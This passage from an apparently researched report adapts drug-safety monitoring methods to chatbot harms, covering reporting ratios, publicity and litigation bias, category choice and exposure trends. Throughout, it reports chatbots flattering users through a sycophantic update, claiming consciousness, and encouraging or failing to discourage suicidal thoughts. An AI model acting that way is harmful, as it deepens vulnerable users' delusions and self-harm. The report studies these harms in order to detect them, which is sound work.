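Many analysts instead require the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) notes that this rule performed better alone than with a minimum for the ratio itself. The threshold also matters more than the formula. If it is low, staff get more false alarms than they can investigate, but raising it delays the discovery of real harms.

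A PRR of 4 could arise because Chatbot A's users are four times as likely to become deluded, but it could also arise because A had more press coverage of delusions or because its users suffer fewer other harms. Cutroneo and colleagues call the number a "signal of disproportionate reporting", and reserve the word "signal" for a pattern that still looks credible after further evaluation, including a clinical review of the reports. They advise against using the ratios to rank products by safety. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that a product is safe, because people may report that harm less often.

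The method also can't detect a chatbot that increases every kind of harm by the same proportion. If Chatbot A doubled every kind of harm among its users, each harm would keep its share of the reports and every ratio would stay at 1.

This blind spot is more serious for chatbots than for drugs. The European Medicines Agency assumes that the comparison reports cover a diverse set of products, most of which do not cause the event. Chatbots resemble one another much more than drugs do, and many share the same tendency to agree with users. If they all caused delusions to the same extent, none would stand out. A database that covers only chatbots can show that one is unusual, but not that chatbots in general cause delusions. It would need reports about other products, such as games and social media, coded in the same way, to show that.

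One product may also dominate the database, which would leave few reports about other products to compare it with. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 126 of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*.

### What a lawsuit does to the ratios

Now suppose a family sues the maker of Chatbot A over a suicide, and the case makes the news. Over the next month the database receives 200 more reports about A, all of them about suicides:

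PRR for delusions = (40 / 400) / (30 / 600) = 0.10 / 0.05 = 2

The ratio has halved although nothing about delusions has changed. Ten more suicide reports would push it below 2, and an analyst following the usual threshold would drop the investigation.

This effect is called masking, or competition bias. Reports about other products can also hide a harm. If publicity about Chatbot B had instead added 60 delusion reports to the comparison row, that row would have contained 90 delusions in 660 reports, and A's original ratio of 4 would have fallen to about 1.5. Some researchers use "masking" only for this second case. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, tests for it separately from "event competition", in which a product's own reports of one harm hide another, as in the first example.

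According to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. A new chatbot database would be small, so masking would probably be a bigger problem there.

To check for masking, analysts can repeat the calculation without the competing reports. In the example, leaving out the 200 new reports restores the ratio of 4. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of drugs that may cause bone to die. When they removed reports about the drugs that dominated the data, the estimates for other drugs rose about 2.35-fold. But *Risk of Bleeding Associated With Antidepressants* mentions an earlier analysis in which removing reports about drugs that prevent blood clots made a negligible difference.

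If analysts of chatbot harms remove every report coded as suicide, they also lose some cases of delusion, because the report of a man who became deluded and then killed himself has both codes. They can avoid this by setting aside the reports received after the lawsuit instead, but then they ignore anything new in those reports.

The lawsuit can also create a signal. Suppose suicides made up 10% of reports before the lawsuit, both for Chatbot A (20 of 200) and for the other products (60 of 600), a ratio of 1. After the lawsuit, A has 220 suicides among 400 reports, or 55%, and its ratio is 5.5. Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias. The new reports may all be true, since publicity can prompt families to report deaths they had not connected with a chatbot. But the jump doesn't show that A differs from its competitors, because their users' families have had no such prompt.

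The HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, the subject of mass litigation in the United States, shows how large the distortion can be. Qi and colleagues found that its reporting odds ratio for bone death was 157.9 in the FDA's data, where lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. When they used only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.33, close to the 6.24 in Canada's database. The litigation had inflated the ratio about 25-fold, but bone death was still reported disproportionately often without it.

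A chatbot database could not rely on health professionals in the same way, because users and relatives are likely to supply most of its reports. But it can record who filed each report and when it arrived, so analysts can compare results with and without lawyers' reports, and before and after a lawsuit. The first comparison will be incomplete because, as Qi and colleagues point out, reports solicited by law firms can also arrive through consumers or with the reporter's occupation left blank. Lawyers' reports should stay in the database, since they may include the best chat logs.

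Publicity affects the reporting of some harms more than others. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, notes that people may report striking events such as suicidality more readily and overlook less noticeable ones. In a chatbot database, people would probably overlook dependence and drift.

Publicity also produces duplicate reports. If a mother, her lawyer and a journalist each report the same death, that one death meets the three-report minimum. Qi and colleagues removed 4.1 million duplicate rows from 24.8 million in the FDA's data, or about one in six. Some cases still had several case numbers because they had arrived through different channels. For part of their analysis, the researchers looked for these by matching the drug, treatment date, event date, sex and country. Chatbot reports often have only vague dates, so staff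 will have to read and compare the accounts.

### How the categories change the ratio

The choice of categories can matter as much as publicity. The table shows several ways of grouping the same reports, using the database as it stood before the lawsuit.

| Category | Chatbot A (200 reports) | Other products (600 reports) | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delusions | 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Delusions that the chatbot is conscious | 30 | 5 | 18 |
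| All other delusions | 10 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Any psychological harm | 100 | 300 | 1 |

A single label for psychological harm, as in the OECD monitor, hides Chatbot A's excess of delusions. Splitting the delusions by type shows that nearly all the excess concerns the belief that the chatbot is conscious. Investigators could then check whether Chatbot A claims to be conscious more often than its competitors do.

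Splitting a category can hide a signal when reports are few. Suppose the analyst had looked earlier in the year, when A had 8 delusions among 40 reports and the other products had 6 among 120. The PRR would again be 4 and would pass the threshold. If coders had spread A's 8 reports evenly over four narrower terms, each term would have had only two reports, below the minimum of three. Analysts can also find false signals by trying many splits until one looks alarming. They should therefore choose the categories before they see the results, and treat any later split as an idea to test on new reports.

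Qi and colleagues had to work with a category that was too broad. MedDRA, the dictionary that drug regulators use, has no separate preferred term for avascular necrosis, in which bone such as the hip dies after losing its blood supply. Coders enter it under "Osteonecrosis". Most reports under that term concern osteonecrosis of the jaw, a different condition associated with different drugs. The researchers excluded 9,804 reports in which other details, such as a dental problem, pointed to the jaw. Of 47 drugs with a signal, 27 still had one after checks for jaw cases and litigation.

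The European Medicines Agency recommends preferred terms for routine screening. It also suggests combining terms when a reporter with a single patient could not reasonably choose between them. By that test, a chatbot database should combine "delusion" with "delusion of grandeur" but keep delusions separate from suicide attempts. Delusion and epistemic drift are harder to separate. Analysts should test them both separately and together, and be cautious about any signal that appears in only one analysis.

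### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Disproportionality works without exposure data, but it cannot show whether chatbots are becoming safer over time. Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework for assessing that. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods.

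The analyst can be most confident when an authoritative source measures the quantity directly. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources and, if those are not enough, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, the analyst uses the two trends to place the question in one of four trajectories.

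| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current approach |

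If the analyst cannot estimate one of the trends, or cannot tell the two apart reliably, the question is "unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues apply this to American users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
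|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and the harmful share fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds. The paper gives the last step as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3/1.7 is about 1.76. The division should be 1.7/3, which is about 0.57, so the conclusion still holds.

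"Harmful" here describes what the chatbot wrote. Nobody knows how many of the four million conversations left a person worse off.

To estimate exposure, the researchers started from ChatGPT's published user numbers. They scaled these up to cover other chatbots and then down to American users. The result was about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these numbers by OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users discuss suicidal plans or intent in a given week, and then applied the failure rates from OpenAI's tests of its models. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

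- OpenAI's rates, both for how often users discuss suicide and for how often the chatbot replies badly, hold for every company's chatbots.
- The 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025, holds for every week of both years and for American users.
- Each user in the 0.15% has one such conversation a week.
- Shares of web traffic match shares of users, and about 18% of ChatGPT's users are American.
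- User numbers grew in a straight line between the published figures.
- Chatbots fail as often in ordinary conversations as in OpenAI's tests.

The last assumption conflicts with OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, which explains that the company chose test examples likely to produce bad replies and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

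The 0.15% doesn't affect the harmful share because it multiplies both harm and exposure, so it cancels out. The share is an average of OpenAI's failure rates, weighted by the number of conversations. The researchers put those rates at 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By a rough reconstruction from their figures, about 3.2 million of the year's 4 million harmful conversations took place before August. The yearly figure of 33% is therefore too low for the first seven months and too high for the last three. The fall in the failure rate comes entirely from the effect the researchers assumed for two new versions of ChatGPT's model.

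The most important assumption is that one company's rates hold for all chatbots, because nobody has comparable data for the others. ChatGPT's share of use had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025. If other chatbots accounted for 40% of conversations in 2025 and did not improve, the harmful share would be 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60%, or about 44%, which is still below the earlier 60%. The overall share would have stayed at 60% only if the other chatbots had failed in every conversation. If OpenAI's tests reflect real improvement, it is therefore fairly certain that the overall share fell, but not by how much. Harm could also have increased for some groups, such as teenagers who use companion apps, even if the average fell.

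Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These weights come from a simulation in which each harm estimate could plausibly be half or double its value and each exposure estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5, margins the researchers chose by rough judgement. The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. An error in the number of users would affect both and mostly cancel out, so the simulation overstates the uncertainty from this source. It also does not account for the possibility that the tests do not reflect ordinary conversations at all.

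### What the databases would have shown

The researchers also searched the two incident databases for the same harm. In the AI Incident Database, a language model identified the matching entries and estimated how many instances of harm each described.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |
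| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Two composite entries account for nearly all of the jump in the first row. One is based on OpenAI's statistics about suicidal users, and the other describes chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. A reader who saw only the total could wrongly conclude that severe harm had surged in 2025.

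After the researchers excluded composites and duplicates, individual cases tripled in both databases, about as fast as estimated exposure grew. Taken literally, this would mean the risk per conversation had not changed. But with only one or two cases in 2024, a single extra report would change the result. Under the researchers' own procedure, analysts should abstain when either year has fewer than three matching entries, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024. The researchers nevertheless describe the database counts as consistent with their estimate that harm increased.

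Their analysis of self-driving cars shows what is possible with better data. American companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The weight for "mitigating" was 91%, largely because the crash count came from a mandatory register.

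### The cluster of mid-2025

A yearly comparison cannot show which version of a chatbot caused a change. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* reports when the harms began for 86 accounts, and these dates cluster between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT a memory of users' past conversations. At least five explanations fit the cluster, so the timing alone does not show that GPT-4o caused it.

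| Explanation | Why it fits | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The sycophantic update | It arrived in late April | Whether delusional messages rose during the days it was live |
| Memory of past conversations | It arrived in April and remained | Whether users with memory switched off had fewer harms |
| More users | Use grew throughout the year | The number of harms per user |
| Publicity | Detailed press stories appeared from April | Whether reports about other chatbots rose too |
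| The timing of the survey | It ran from August 2025 to February 2026 | A later survey with the same questions |

The update was live for only days, so it cannot alone explain a cluster that lasted about six months. GPT-4o as a whole cannot alone explain a rise in April either, because OpenAI had released it in May 2024.

Memory fits the timing better, and some users blame it. One woman told CBS News that she had used ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half before its replies changed that April. She said many people she had met with similar experiences "started to spiral because of that memory change". Her account is a good reason to investigate memory, but people who compare their experiences may come to share an explanation. Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* notes that the sycophantic version followed soon after the memory launch, so most users would struggle to tell the two effects apart.

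Some harms began before the memory upgrade. Futurism's *Reality Break* describes a man, Jacquez, who had already been in hospital and was in active psychosis when the upgrade arrived. It may have made him worse, but it cannot have started his illness. A record with only the date of his worst episode could wrongly place him in the cluster.

Publicity also overlapped with the cluster. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes an early analysis of 17 cases that drew on news articles from April to June 2025. Such articles may have led readers to recognise a harm that had begun months earlier and to date it from when they noticed it.

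The survey's timing could produce a decline in reported cases after September even if the harms had continued at the same rate. Symptoms lasted a median of four months in the 84 accounts that gave a duration, so someone who became deluded in December could easily still have been deluded when the survey closed on 2 February, and therefore unlikely to report it. The small number of later cases is no evidence that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was safer.

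The cluster justifies asking OpenAI for data on delusional conversations before and after each change. Investigators would need the exact release dates, some of which are public. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update for users in distress to 3 October. If OpenAI introduced a change gradually, the most informative comparison would be between people who had received it and similar people who had not yet.

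For routine monitoring, analysts can follow the disproportionality ratio over time. The European Medicines Agency notes that the ratio is less sensitive to general publicity about a product than a raw count of reports. But if the ratio is based on all reports to date, a faulty version that is live for a few days would barely change it. Analysts should therefore also calculate the ratio for short periods, using the date on which each harm began.

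### The right instrument for each harm

Reports work best for rare harms with few other causes. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend health records for events that are common anyway, such as heart attacks, because doctors seldom suspect that a drug caused them. For example, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that European health records could have revealed in 2000 or 2001 that the painkiller rofecoxib was linked to heart attacks, about four years before the signal appeared in spontaneous reports.

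| Harm | Best source for finding new problems | Best source for measuring frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Reports with chat logs | Health records that include chatbot use |
| Dependence | Reports and users' own accounts | Repeated surveys, with company data on hours of use |
| Epistemic drift | Company logs, read across many conversations | Repeated surveys |
| Escalation of self-harm | Reports with chat logs | Health and death records linked to company logs |

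Health records are the right way to measure the risk of psychosis, because many people with severe symptoms eventually reach a hospital. But until hospitals routinely record chatbot use, incident reports will remain the main source of data. Company logs are a poor substitute. *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis or mania does not distinguish psychosis from delusions associated with AI.

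Surveys are suited to measuring dependence because it is probably too common and too gradual for case reports. Company data can supply accurate hours of use, which people often misjudge.

Detecting drift also requires repeated surveys. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that clinical delusions may be only the most severe expression of a wider change in how people engage with philosophical questions. If so, a system that collects only cases of illness would miss most of the change.

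Reports of self-harm are useful for discovering how a chatbot fails, since one complete chat log can reveal a dangerous kind of reply. However, they cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, because they leave out the attempts that a chatbot prevented. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to link company logs to hospital and death records, with users' consent and strict privacy rules, and compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots.
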